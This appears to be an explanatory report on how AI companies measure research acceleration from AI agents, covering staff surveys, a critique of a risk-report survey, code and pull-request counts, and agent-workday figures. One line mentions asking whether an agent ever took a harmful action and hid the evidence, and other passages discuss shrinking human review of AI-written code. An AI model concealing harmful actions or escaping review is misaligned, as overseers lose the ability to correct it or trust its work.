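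METR ran its own survey from February to April 2026, partly to show how to ask the question better, and analyzed answers from 349 people. The largest group was 129 academics and PhD students, and the others included 87 software engineers, 71 other researchers and 48 founders or managers. They had been programming for 12 years on average but had used AI agents for only seven months.

METR asked respondents one question about speed and three about value. For value, it asked how many months they would have needed without AI to deliver work as valuable as last month's, and what fraction of the value they would have delivered without AI. It also asked how many copies of them, with the same skills but no AI, their team would need to hire to replace them.

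The median answers to the three value questions ranged from 1.4 to 2, while the median answer to the speed question was 3. METR had expected the speed answer to be higher, but was surprised that the gap wasn't larger, because it thought many people would be using AI for work they would otherwise have skipped.

The answers about value were less consistent than they should have been. Someone who would have needed two months without AI to match last month's work should also say that they would have delivered half the value without it, but METR found a meaningful discrepancy between the two sets of answers. METR had also expected the number of copies to be higher than the number of months, because people who share a job lose time coordinating, but the answers did not clearly show this. Respondents seem to have had a rough sense that AI helped a lot and turned it into a number differently each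 time.

Asked the same question about three dates, the median respondent estimated an uplift in value of 1.3x in March 2025 and 2x in March 2026, and forecast 2.5x for March 2027. The March 2026 figure is in line with what Anthropic's staff reported in the survey for Claude Opus 4.6. The 2025 figure is harder to trust because it is close to the gain that developers in METR's first trial believed they were getting at the time, when AI was actually slowing them down. The people in the survey did different work and may really have gained 30%, but they could equally be remembering the same mistaken impression.

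METR also examined the seven people who put their uplift at 10 or more on at least two value questions. It could see public work from two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain. It was suspicious of two others because their descriptions didn't match what it thought agents could do. One probably had agents doing an impressive amount of useful work, though METR thought the gain was in quantity rather than value. The other two gave too little information to judge.

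To check these answers, METR asked respondents what they would give up to keep their AI tools for a month. The median answer was 29% of their salary. If pay tracked the value of a person's work, someone with an uplift of 1.4 would lose 29% of their pay without AI. That uplift is at the low end of the value answers. METR considers this weak evidence because it used an AI model to estimate salaries, some people offered more than their estimated pay, and employers get most of the benefit from the tools.

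The respondents were far from a random sample. METR found them through GitHub, academic directories, the social network X and its own staff's contacts, and only about 2% of the people it emailed responded. It paid about 70% of the participants, an average of $200 each. It removed 10 people whose answers had many problems, such as working hours that added up to far more than a full week. About two-thirds of respondents had at least one such problem, so a strict filter would have removed most of them.

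### A survey used to rule out a risk

An employer can also ask staff whether a model is capable enough to be dangerous. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* examines Anthropic's use of such a survey in its February 2026 risk report. Anthropic argued there that Claude Opus 4.6 and its less capable models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. Opus 4.6 scored near the top of most of Anthropic's tests of autonomy, so the tests could no longer show what it couldn't do, and Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees.

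The most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. The lowest answer staff could choose was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so the results would have looked the same whether all 16 thought the chance was 45% or 1%. METR called this a significant issue, because a company can't show that a risk is very low when the lowest answer covers every chance below 50%.

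Five of the 16 participants at first chose a higher answer. Anthropic contacted them and concluded that they had either been thinking of an easier or different threshold or become more doubtful on reflection. It then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold. But one of the five had never directly given a new answer. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different". METR objected that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one.

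METR had a more general concern about these conversations, which Anthropic held only with people whose answers implied more risk. Employees may feel more pressure to play down a risk in a conversation than on a form. METR had no reason to think Anthropic pressed anyone hard, but it saw only summaries of the conversations.

The form's wording may also have influenced the answers. Its title included "ASL 4", a level of Anthropic's safety policy that calls for stronger safeguards, and staff read at the start that their answers were a main input to the decision on that level. The key question was in a table about capabilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". METR considered the wording and the small number of respondents minor issues. It was more worried that staff can't answer such questions accurately, especially about how much better a model would do with improved tools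 when they have spent little time with it.

METR still agreed that the risk was very low, based on its own tests of Opus 4.6 and on months of public use without any credible report of the model automating a whole field of research. With only the risk report's evidence, it would probably have disagreed.

Anthropic responded to METR's criticisms mostly by planning corrections to its risk report. On 27 April 2026, METR gave Anthropic two versions of its review, one of the report as it stood and one that assumed the changes METR expected. The second version drops the complaint about the missing answer, because METR expected Anthropic to make clear that one respondent had not answered directly, but it keeps the other criticisms of the survey. METR recommends that readers use the original version. Anthropic could have stopped METR from publishing either version, but it allowed both and removed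 nothing from them.

METR recommended adding an answer option such as "<1% chance" or letting people enter any percentage. It also asked for more respondents, neutral wording, and a description of how long each person had used the model. In the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic published its survey results along with examples of the model falling short of the company's own researchers. Outsiders can assess these examples for themselves, which they can't do with a count of opinions.

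### Which way the answers lean

The developers in METR's first trial overestimated AI's effect by a factor of about 1.5, and surveys generally report larger gains than experiments do. The surveys may not be wrong by the same amount, because most of them date from 2025 or later, when agents were much better, while most of the experiments date from 2024 or earlier. METR's own trial is the only study it knows of that both asked people how much AI affected their speed and measured the effect.

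METR's staff reported the smallest gains in value of any group in its survey. They may have corrected for earlier overestimates, which they know about, and METR weakly favors this explanation. But they may instead have corrected too much, or their work may suit AI less. If the first explanation is right, people who haven't thought about the problem overestimate their gains.

Self-selection can distort a poll more than any individual's misjudgment. Suppose 20 of the invented laboratory's 100 researchers are heavy users with an uplift of 4 and the other 80 have an uplift of 1.5, so the true mean is 2 and the true median is 1.5. If half of the heavy users and a tenth of the others reply to a poll in the laboratory's chat, the 18 answers have a mean of 2.9 and a median of 4, even though every answer is accurate. The error could go the other way if the busiest users of agents ignore polls. But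 METR found that people who used AI more reported larger gains, so a poll that attracts enthusiasts will usually give too high a result.

Work that people wouldn't have done without AI also inflates answers about speed, as the extras did for the researcher in the example, but it can be valuable. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors in Anthropic's programming interface by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. Anthropic says this work wouldn't have happened otherwise, so it didn't save anyone four years, but customers presumably noticed the improvement. A question about speed can even understate the gain when AI makes it possible to do more valuable work than people could have done before.

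An employer's interests can bias the result upward or downward. Anthropic sells the agents its staff are rating, and KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reported in November 2026 that the company planned to go public that month, so high answers help it commercially. In a risk report, low answers help it argue that a model needs no further safeguards. METR judged that Anthropic's public risk report of August 2026 "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". There is no evidence that staff deliberately skewed their answers in either direction, but the company decides what to ask and which results to publish. METR saw internal surveys of uplift broken down by team, while the public figures combine everyone who answered.

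People also report only the effects they see in their own work. A programmer who opens three times as many pull requests may not notice the extra hours colleagues spend reviewing them, and Anthropic says human review has become a bottleneck. This makes the sum of individual answers too high for the company as a whole. Agents that work without anyone directing them push the sum in the other direction, because nobody counts that output as part of their own speedup. Anthropic's staff told METR that AI mostly sped up research by assisting people, but METR saw signs that fully autonomous work would soon matter more. If so, surveys of individuals will miss a growing part of AI's contribution.

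### What surveys are still good for

Surveys are cheap and easy to run inside an AI company, and they cover far more kinds of work than a trial can. They can also measure how a gain changes over time better than they measure its size. If an uplift rises from 2 to 3 and staff always overestimate by a factor of 1.5, they will report 3 and then 4.5. Both answers are too high, but the 50% growth between them is correct. This works only if the wording, the respondents and their degree of optimism stay the same. METR wants to survey the same people again, which would also let it compare their forecast of 2.5 for March 2027 with what they report then.

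METR mainly advises AI companies to ask about value instead of speed, and to ask managers or the people who study productivity as well as individual staff. Managers already have to decide whether AI is worth what the company spends on it, so they may judge its value more realistically. They can also see delays that one researcher's agents cause for others. But managers who pushed for the tools have their own reasons to believe in them.

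Staff can also answer useful questions that don't call for a number. One Anthropic employee wrote that people have the ideas and the models implement, test and evaluate them about ten times faster than before. Unlike an average uplift of 4 or 12, that account suggests which step now limits the work. METR also asked its respondents, who may be the only people who know, how they check what agents do and whether an agent had ever taken a harmful action and tried to hide the evidence.

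METR would also like to take AI tools away for a month from some of the people who answer the question about giving them up, so that respondents have a reason to think about what the tools are worth to them. A company might find it hard to recruit people for this, since many developers refused to give up AI for half of their tasks. It would also lose some of the participants' work during that month.

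## Counting code, releases and experiments

Companies also have records that don't depend on anyone's opinion. The software that stores a company's code logs every change and its author, and a computer cluster logs every experiment. Counting these takes little work, and the counts cover everyone and can go back to the years before AI agents. But code helps a research laboratory only once someone has merged it, run something with it and used the result, and some of the gain from faster coding can disappear at each step.

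Programmers save their work as commits, which are small batches of changes, each with a short description. They group commits into a pull request, and once a colleague has reviewed it, they merge it into a repository, the collection of files that makes up a project. When a version is ready for users, they publish it as a release.

### From lines of code to released software

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) measured the gain at each of these stages. They followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the main website for sharing code, and combined its public records with Microsoft's confidential data on who used GitHub Copilot. They compared three generations of tools: autocomplete, which suggests code as a developer types; agents that a developer supervises; and agents that work on a task independently and return a finished pull request.

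People often try a new tool just as they are getting busy, so their output would have risen anyway. To allow for this, Demirer and colleagues matched each adopter with a developer who had been about as active over the previous 12 weeks and had submitted a pull request on the same date one year earlier. They went back a year because many developers who showed no sign of using AI in 2025 were probably using it privately. They compared how the output of each pair changed. Their main estimates cover weeks 21 to 30 after adoption, when the initial experimentation had died down.

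In this comparison, anything else that made developers busier than the year before would look like an effect of AI. The researchers therefore ran the same analysis on two tools without AI. They found no lasting effect from a paid GitHub subscription and a 23% increase in commits from Docker, which packages software so that it runs on any computer. Some of that increase may be real, so the researchers treat 23% as the most their method could exaggerate. Agents that developers supervised raised commits by 109%.

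| What they counted | Gain from autocomplete | Gain from supervised agents | Gain from agents that work alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 228% | 741% | 658% |
| Files changed | 51% | 187% | 52% |
| Commits | 36% | 109% | 34% |
| Pull requests | 11% | 65% | 72% |
| Repositories worked on | 14% | 26% | 14% |
| Releases | 10% | 20% | Not measured |

Adding up the three columns gives the paper's main result of about 180% more commits, 50% more repositories and 30% more releases. The release figure excludes agents that work alone, because they can't publish a release themselves. Without those agents, the gain in commits is 145%, still almost five times the gain in releases.

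These are averages of each developer's percentage gain, which can differ a lot from the gain in total output. If one developer goes from 1 commit a week to 2 and another from 100 to 110, the average gain is 55%, but together they produce 11% more. In the study, supervised agents raised commits by 217% among the least active quarter of developers and by 62% among the most active quarter. Adding the three tools together for the most active quarter gives a gain of about 90%, half the headline figure. Full-time engineers at an AI company are probably more like that quarter than like occasional contributors.

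Demirer and colleagues attribute the shrinking gain to the human work that each stage still needs, since more code doesn't help much unless someone reviews it and decides what belongs in the next version. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between the output of one stage and the human effort at the next, which makes the two strong complements. If both matter equally at a stage, doubling the incoming code without adding human effort raises that stage's output by 21%, and unlimited code would raise it by only 26%. A tool that helps at a later stage avoids some of these losses. For example, agents that work alone increased pull requests by more than they increased commits, because they open pull requests themselves.

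A team that publishes a new version every month will show no gain in release counts, even if each version contains twice as much. Releases also lag behind code, and the estimated gain in releases built up gradually over the 30 weeks after adoption. That gain comes only from developers who had published something in the weeks before they adopted the tool. It varies from 29% for Claude Code to about zero for the two other supervised agents.

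The researchers also checked whether people used the extra software, using monthly data from the Apple App Store, Google Play, the Chrome Web Store and SourceForge, a site for downloading programs. Releases of new apps have risen since mid-2025, sharply at Apple and Chrome and more mildly at Google, with little change at SourceForge. But total use of new apps in their first three months didn't rise in any of the four, and a growing share never reached even a modest audience. The additional apps may be poor, or people may need time to find them, and the data can't show which. A laboratory's researchers don't have to wait for strangers to discover the tools they build, so they might use a larger share of them.

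Commit counts may also be becoming less meaningful. Anthropic notes that GitHub recorded about a billion commits in 2025 and 275 million a week by mid-2026, a pace of about 14 billion a year. The output of useful software probably did not grow 14-fold.

### A company that tried to double its pull requests

He et al. followed a single organization from before most of its staff used AI until AI wrote about 90% of its pull requests. Their data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026, at the company whose technology chief had asked engineers to double their output. The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, 2.09 times as many.

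The company as a whole opened 3.1 times as many, which implies that it had about 1.5 times as many active developers. Unusually productive newcomers could have raised the average, but output also rose by a factor of 2.3 among the 246 developers who were active throughout.

The preferred estimate of AI's own effect, 1.46, is smaller than 2.09 because it excludes anything that changed for the whole company at once. The remaining factor of about 1.4 has no clear cause. Part of it may come from changes unrelated to AI, such as a new process or a push to finish a product. Part may come from tools that one engineer built with AI and everyone used, which this method would not count as an effect of AI.

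The comparison group also included some AI users. Of the 113 developers with no recorded use of the company's two main AI tools, 36 had opened at least one pull request that the company labeled as written by AI. When the researchers counted these 36 as adopters, the simplest version of their estimate rose from 42% to 51%.

Developers opened about 12% more pull requests when they started using AI, and the gain grew as they used it more. This could be because they got better at working with agents or because the agents improved. He et al. tried to separate these explanations by looking for jumps after new model releases, but they found an equally large jump after a made-up release date in August 2025. Demirer et al. found clearer signs that models mattered. Among people who adopted Claude Code in its first weeks, the gain was fairly steady until Claude Opus 4.5 came out in November 2025, then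 rose sharply. Early users of autocomplete, whose underlying model didn't change during the study, showed no such rise.

Better models and practice with agents both count as AI's contribution, so the distinction doesn't affect the size of today's gain. It matters for forecasts because gains from practice should level off once everyone has learned to use agents, while gains from better models can continue.

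Adopting AI raised output by 44% in repositories created since 2022. In older ones, the gain was 12%, which could be due to chance. This fits METR's first trial, in which experts working on large, old projects gained nothing. AI researchers often write new code for each experiment, so their gain may be closer to 44%, though the newer repositories also used more modern programming languages and tools.

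### When people know what the company is counting

The company's engineers knew that it was counting their merged pull requests. When a number becomes a target, people may learn to raise it without doing more of what it was supposed to measure, a problem often called Goodhart's law. An engineer can split one change into three pull requests, or submit trivial fixes that used to wait for a larger update.

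He and colleagues looked for this in several ways. If engineers were splitting their work, pull requests should have become smaller, but the median grew from 35 lines to 61, and the share with ten lines or fewer fell from 31% to 22%. If engineers were responding to the announcement, output should have jumped soon after it, but the change then was small, and output rose mostly when each developer started using AI.

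The researchers also sorted pull requests by type, using their titles and similar labels. After allowing for differences between developers, they estimated that AI adopters opened 2.1 times as many pull requests for new features, 2.6 times as many for bug fixes and 1.9 times as many for routine maintenance. The rise in bug fixes is hard to interpret because some may repair faults in code that AI wrote. Developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written pull request with a bug fix than with a new feature, which is some evidence against that explanation, but the researchers couldn't see whether a fix touched the same files as the earlier pull request.

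Longer hours explain little of the gain. The average developer was active on 15.2 days a month instead of 14.1, and a larger share of the activity came outside normal hours. The extra days account for at most a fifth of the increase in pull requests.

These checks make it unlikely that engineers met the target through tricks, but they don't show how much the additional code was worth. Pull requests became longer without touching more files, as would happen if AI wrote wordier code for the same job. Lines changed per developer rose by a factor of 2.4, so a company that counted lines instead of pull requests would have reported a larger gain.

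### How reviewing affects the count

A company can also merge more code by checking it less carefully. At the company with the doubling target, the share of pull requests with at least one human comment fell from 39% to 21% as reviewers' load grew. Pull requests written with AI took about 20% longer to go from first human review to decision than others of similar size by the same author in the same month.

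The delays shrank overall in 2026 but persisted for pull requests that a person commented on. At the worst point in 2025, the slowest tenth of all merged pull requests took at least 66 hours from start to finish, and this figure then fell. Among pull requests that a person commented on, it peaked at 114 hours and was still about 73 in 2026, compared with 63 before the surge. He and colleagues conclude that the company sped up by sending fewer changes through careful review. Some of the rise in merged code therefore reflects a change in the company's standards, and any loss of quality might not appear until later.

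AI research code shows signs of the same change. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers public repositories from 224 organizations, most of them prominent AI developers. By the end of the period studied, 17% of pull requests had traces of AI-written code. Someone other than the author reviewed about 80% of pull requests without such traces, the same share as in early 2024. The review rate for pull requests with traces was typically about 8 percentage points lower. That gap disappears when the calculation is weighted by contributor, so a few prolific people may be responsible for it.

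The review rate fell below 30% for the contributors with the strongest evidence of automation, whom the paper calls fleet operators. Their rate was only about 50% in early 2024, before agents were in use, so agents can't explain the whole difference. Much AI use also leaves no trace in a pull request, and companies may review their private code more strictly than their public code.

### Code merged at Anthropic

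Anthropic reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from the low single digits before Claude Code was released in February 2025. That share alone doesn't determine the speedup. For an engineer who used to write 100 lines a day, Claude's share would be 80% in either of two cases. If Claude now writes 80 of those 100 lines, output is unchanged. If the engineer still writes 100 lines and Claude adds 400, output has grown fivefold.

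The number of lines merged per engineer stayed flat from 2021 to 2024, began to climb in 2025, and by the second quarter of 2026 was eight times that level. If Claude wrote 80% of this larger output, the remaining 20% would be 1.6 times everything an engineer used to merge. Engineers who now mostly direct and review Claude's work are unlikely to be typing more than they did in 2024, so the two figures don't quite agree.

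Anthropic's explanation is that its records miss some of the code Claude writes, and that other software generated some of the lines not credited to Claude. The company's leaders have put Claude's share at 90% or more, counting scripts and experimental code that never reach the main codebase. At 90%, the rest of the code would be 0.8 times the old output, which is easier to believe.

Anthropic calls the eightfold increase "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", because counting lines measures quantity, not quality. It also says that it doesn't reward staff for lines of code, so they have less reason to pad their work than engineers with a target to meet. Many, but not all, of its staff think that Claude's code was worse than human code in late 2025 and about as good by mid-2026. If that view is right, quality explains less of the overstatement than it did in late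 2025.

Anthropic gives no matching figures for the later steps, such as finished experiments or improvements that reached a new model. The next step, human review, has become a bottleneck, and Claude now reads proposed changes before they merge. The company tested this reviewer on past changes and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on the Claude website. Employees working with its best models also produce more ideas and tools than the company can pursue.

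### From eight times the code to researcher uplift

The estimate by Kwa that eight times the code implies a researcher uplift of about 2.8 rests on five assumptions:

- Before AI, researchers spent half their time coding. This is about the median of what people considered reasonable when Kwa asked them.
- The value of a researcher's work follows the Cobb-Douglas formula, with code and everything else as the two inputs.
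- AI speeds up only coding, so the amount of other work stays the same.
- A new line of code is as useful as an old one.
- Researchers divide their time in the way that produces the most research.

Researcher uplift is then the growth in code raised to the power of coding's share of time, so 8^0.5, or 2.83.

The uplift depends heavily on the half-and-half split. Because 8 is 2 cubed, the uplift is above 2 only if coding took more than a third of researchers' time. It would be 1.9 if coding took 30% of their time and 3.5 if it took 60%.

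The result depends much less on σ, the elasticity of substitution between code and other work, than it would if only the speedup on coding were known, because the amount of code already reflects how researchers changed their use of time. The table shows what eight times as much code would imply for different values of σ.

| Elasticity of substitution (σ) | Speedup on coding | Share of time now spent coding | Researcher uplift |
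|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 114 | 3.5% | 2.56 |
| 0.5 | 23 | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8 | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 83% | 2.91 |
| 3 | 4.2 | 95% | 3.07 |

If σ is low, researchers merge eight times as much code only because coding has become extremely fast, and they spend most of the time they save on other work. If σ is high, they now spend almost all of their time coding, so a much smaller speedup is enough to explain the same increase in code. The uplift is nearly 3 in both cases.

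This agreement is partly luck. Kwa shows that the effect of σ almost cancels out when code grows by a factor of about 7.4, which is close to Anthropic's figure of 8. If that figure rose to 20, the same formulas would give an uplift of 3.4 when σ is 0.5 and 6.0 when σ is 2. The method will therefore become less precise as the amount of code grows.

The amount of code merged also sets a lower bound on σ. If code and other work had to stay in fixed proportions, researchers who once spent half their time coding could at most double both, so they could never merge eight times as much code. Kwa thinks coding is probably less than 23 times as fast as before and that researchers still spend more than 17% of their time on it, which would put σ at 0.5 or higher.

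That conflicts with the elasticity of 0.25 from the GitHub study. In Kwa's model, a σ of 0.25 would require coding to be about 270 times as fast. The two numbers measure somewhat different things, and the GitHub study covered open-source developers rather than Anthropic researchers. But if the true value at Anthropic is near 0.25, the most likely explanation is that many of the new lines are worth less than the old ones, which would violate the fourth assumption.

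### Wordy code and code that hardly matters

The evidence on wordiness comes from METR's first trial. Ten developers finished pull requests both with and without AI, and the pull requests done with AI added between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines. Kwa uses 1.83 as a central value but calls it sketchy. Dividing an eightfold increase in code by 1.83 leaves 4.4 times as much real code, which gives an uplift of about 2.1 in the simplest model.

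Kwa doubts that wordiness inflates the total by much more than a factor of two, because of when the growth happened. Code per person was 2.5 times the old level in late 2025, 5.8 times in early 2026 and 8 times in the spring. Claude was already writing most of the code by late 2025, and the newer models don't seem much wordier than earlier ones, so most of the growth from 2.5 to 8 must have another cause. The argument is weaker if researchers have stopped reading what agents write, a possibility Kwa acknowledges, since nobody would then notice the code getting longer.

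A separate problem is that AI probably speeds up unimportant code more than important code. In another version of the model, Kwa splits code into low-stakes and high-stakes work and assumes that the speedup on high-stakes code is the cube root of the speedup on low-stakes code. If the two kinds used to take equal time, eight times the code means that low-stakes coding is 23 times as fast and high-stakes coding 2.8 times as fast, which gives an uplift of 2.5. Over the range of splits that Kwa finds plausible, the uplift is between 2.3 and 2.7, or between 1.8 and 2.1 after also correcting for wordiness.

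Some new code does things that nobody would have bothered with before. Kwa tries to set a lower limit on its value. People at METR usually produce this kind of code less than 25 times as fast as they could by hand. If they are spending their time sensibly, it must therefore be worth at least 1/25 as much as the important code they could have written instead.

Nate Rush, one of the researchers behind METR's first trial, agreed that an uplift of 2 was plausible but objected to inferring it from a single measure. In Rush's example, AI code is 1.5 times as wordy and another factor of two in the increase comes from nearly worthless code. That leaves roughly 2.5 times as much real code, which would put the uplift at about 1.6. Rush also worried about which people the average covers. Anthropic also sells software, and a surge in product code could raise the company's average without helping anyone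 train a better model.

Some of the likely errors make the first estimate too low. If AI also makes the other half of researchers' work 1.3 times as fast, that estimate rises from 2.83 to 3.2. Kwa's central estimate is about 2.5 from coding agents alone.

The code count makes an uplift close to 1 hard to defend, because nearly all the extra lines would have to be padding. It doesn't settle whether the uplift is above 2, since fairly ordinary assumptions about wordiness, low-value code and the time researchers used to spend coding can put the uplift above or below that. Anthropic could narrow the range with little effort by asking a model to delete every unnecessary line from samples of its 2024 and 2026 code, seeing how much more the newer code shrinks, and checking what share of the new code belongs to research.

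### Experiments at OpenAI

The number of experiments is a closer measure of research progress than the amount of code. OpenAI says that experiments per active experimenter rose through 2026, and that August was the highest month since it began tracking them in January 2025. The rise coincided with heavier use of Codex, but OpenAI notes that it also had far more computing power than in 2025.

The invented laboratory shows why this confound is hard to remove. With agents, its researchers could each set up five experiments a week, but the cluster could run only 3.6 per researcher, so the weekly count rose from 3 to 3.6. Suppose the laboratory makes the cluster a third larger, so that it can run 4.8 per researcher. The larger cluster would add nothing without agents, because researchers would set up only 3 experiments each. If the laboratory had agents but kept the old cluster, the count would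 stay at 3.6. Most of the rise from 3 to 4.8 needed both, so any split between agents and computers is partly arbitrary.

If agents help managers run their first experiments in years, the number of active experimenters goes up, and the average number of experiments per active experimenter may fall. Researchers might also use agents to run many small tests in place of one large one, much as an engineer can split a pull request.

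In August, OpenAI set a record for experiments per person while tightening its restrictions on Astra and holding back its most advanced work. Counting experiments doesn't distinguish a test that matters for the next model from one that somebody ran because computers were available.

OpenAI's records show that its researchers now post less often in one of the main internal channels where they ask other teams for technical help, and the company knows of no other human-run channel where the questions have moved instead. Several teams that held office hours for troubleshooting experiments saw attendance decline in 2026, and one stopped holding them. Staff say that agents are very good at fixing problems with the company's research systems.

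Nobody has a target for asking fewer questions, so this measure is harder to inflate than a count of code. It also captures help that other counts miss, because a researcher who gets an answer from an agent doesn't have to wait for a colleague or interrupt one. But the number of questions could also fall because the systems have become more reliable, and OpenAI doesn't estimate how much time the change has saved.

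The last step is putting a result to use. OpenAI describes the goal of its research as getting improvements into its core models, which requires a good idea, a way to test it at scale and a training run that includes it. In these accounts, neither OpenAI nor Anthropic reports how many ideas got that far. Such a count would come closer to measuring research acceleration than anything else in a company's logs, but the ideas would need weighting, because one that halves the cost of training is worth far more than one that saves 1%.

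## Measuring how much of the work agents do

Besides counting the code and experiments they produce, AI companies measure how long agents run, how much computing they use, and how much of the work staff hand over to them. OpenAI and Anthropic both published such figures in September 2026. The figures have grown much faster than any estimate of how quickly the two companies' research is advancing. A company can use far more agent time, or hand over far more work, without getting much more research done.

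### Running time and spending at OpenAI

OpenAI measures effort by adding up the running time of the agents in its research organization, counting every eight hours as one workday, and comparing the total with the workdays of its human staff. In mid-August 2026 the ratio was 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. A researcher who keeps four agents running for 6.2 hours of an eight-hour day reaches that ratio. Before June the ratio was below 1, so it more than tripled in about two and a half months.

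This calculation counts everyone in the research organization, including project managers and staff who build infrastructure. If some of them rarely use agents, the ratio for working researchers is higher than 3.1. OpenAI's logs also miss some agent use.

OpenAI also reports that a growing number of researchers run four or more agents at once. That count uses each person's daily peak and includes subagents, which are agents that another agent starts to do part of its job. A researcher who gives one instruction to one agent could therefore be counted if that agent briefly starts several subagents.

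OpenAI also reports how much its researchers spend on inference, which means running a trained model. By mid-August, the median researcher used more than $600 of inference a day, and a researcher at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000. These figures are based on the API prices OpenAI charges outside developers, not on what the computing costs the company. Heavy users have a large effect on the total. Among 100 such researchers, the top ten would use at least $70,000 a day, more than the $60,000 all 100 would use at $600 each.

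Spending can also rise because agents become more expensive. In OpenAI's chart, as described by Willison (2026), the median stayed around $150 a day from June into July, then rose to about $600 by late August. Willison's best guess is that staff had just gained access to the model that OpenAI later released as GPT-6 Astra. If a new model cost three times as much for the same amount of text, the median would rise from $150 to $450 without anyone giving agents more work. A new model may not fully explain the increase, since spending kept rising after 7 August, when OpenAI tightened its restrictions on Astra.

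### Why 3.1 agent-workdays are not 3.1 researchers

OpenAI calls the 3.1 agent-workdays "effort". Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, wrote that the agents "produce more than three days of research output" for every day a person works, which is a claim about output rather than effort. Jungco (2026), in *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here*, noted that the number may sound like the equivalent of three additional researchers.

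Suppose a researcher at the invented laboratory uses 24.8 agent-hours in a day, which is 3.1 agent-workdays. The agents spend 8 of those hours waiting for tests and experiments to finish, and 8 on attempts that the researcher throws away. Another 4.8 go to extras that nobody would have written by hand. That leaves 4 hours of useful coding. If the agents code twice as fast as the researcher, they produce what the researcher would have written in 8 hours.

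The researcher used to spend 4 hours a day coding, so the amount of useful code has doubled. The researcher now spends those 4 hours instructing agents and checking their work, and spends the other 4 as before. The Cobb-Douglas formula, with coding and other work weighted equally, gives an uplift of the square root of 2, or 1.4. Adding 3.1 agents to one person would instead give an uplift of 4.1.

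The true uplift could also be much higher. If the agents coded ten times as fast as the researcher during the same 4 useful hours, they would produce ten times as much code as before and the uplift would be 3.2, but the ratio of agent-workdays to human workdays would still be 3.1. If the agents instead did the same work in half the time, the ratio would fall to 1.55, even though the laboratory would be better off.

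Anthropic's comparable figure is even harder to interpret. About 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering work at any one time on its most-used internal platform in August, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* (2026). Around the clock, that would be 90,000 agent-workdays a day. With a hypothetical staff of 5,000, that is 18 per person, almost six times OpenAI's ratio. This doesn't show that Anthropic gets six times as much help, because the companies may differ on whether an agent waiting for a person's reply counts as working.

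### What kinds of work agents do

If agents only write code, the rest of the work limits how much they can speed up a laboratory, as Amdahl's law describes, so it matters what else they do. OpenAI sorted its agents' output using a classification from Epoch AI, which divides AI development into six phases: deciding what to work on, designing ideas and specifications, building code and datasets, running training and tests, analyzing results, and communicating. OpenAI measured the output in tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads or writes.

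In January 2026, code for research and infrastructure was the largest category. By August every category had grown, and technical help and monitoring training runs had grown notably. More agent work in these two categories could speed up research more than another increase in code would, because it saves researchers time on the half of their job that coding agents previously didn't help with.

High-level planning remained a minimal share of the tokens. This is weak evidence that agents do little planning, because a decision takes fewer tokens than a program. An agent might write 300 tokens to recommend which of two ideas to test and 30,000 tokens of code to test it. If agents made every choice like this and wrote all the code, planning would still be about 1% of their output. OpenAI says more directly that people still set its research priorities and judge which results to pursue.

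### How often agents succeed, and how often people step in

OpenAI thinks success on real tasks may be a more useful measure than the amount of code, but harder to develop and validate. It used an AI agent to classify work that researchers had delegated, and grouped the tasks by how long a person would probably need to do them. It left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. From January to July 2026, success rates generally rose in several groups. But over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention.

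OpenAI's success rate therefore includes tasks that agents completed with human help. If agents succeed at 60 of 100 tasks in this group and someone intervenes in 33 of those 60, the agents complete only 27 on their own. METR's time horizons count only unaided success, so the two kinds of success rate aren't comparable.

The need for intervention doesn't make agents useless. Let h be the hours a task takes by hand, c the hours of attention an agent needs from a person, and q the share of tasks that succeed. If the researcher does every failed task by hand,

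task speedup = h / (c + (1 − q) × h)

With six-hour tasks, one hour of attention and a 60% success rate, the speedup is 1.8. Halving the attention raises it to 2.1, while raising the success rate to 80% raises it to 2.7, because most of the lost time in this example comes from failures. A company could calculate a task speedup this way if it recorded how long each intervention took. Counting interventions isn't enough, because a one-line correction and an afternoon of debugging each count once.

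The same data are relevant to OpenAI's announcement that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. A system can meet that definition and still need help with most half-day tasks. The definition describes what researchers can delegate, and a system could meet it without changing the speed of research much.

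### A skeptical reading of the success rates

Ramez Naam, a technology writer and science fiction author, reads OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat. In *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?* (2026), he accepts that AI already helps to improve itself, but estimates that the feedback loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to be self-sustaining. Rough figures from Cunningham and colleagues imply a smaller factor of about two to four, depending on how much labor counts in research effort. Naam adds that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and that the data need to improve.

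Agents can improve while their success rate stays flat, because researchers choose which tasks to delegate. Suppose that in January researchers delegate 100 routine tasks of four to eight hours, and the agents succeed at 60. In July they delegate 100 routine tasks and 100 harder ones that nobody would have given the agents in January. The agents succeed at 75 of the routine tasks and 45 of the harder ones. The overall rate is still 60%, although the agents have improved and complete twice as many tasks. The success rate can also rise without any improvement in the model, as researchers learn which tasks suit agents.

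Two months later, Naam (2026) made a stronger case in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, using newer data from OpenAI and Google. Naam compared the length of task that agents complete 80% of the time inside each company with estimates of the same models' METR time horizons. The METR estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. From June to October, OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly than extrapolations of METR's trend had predicted.

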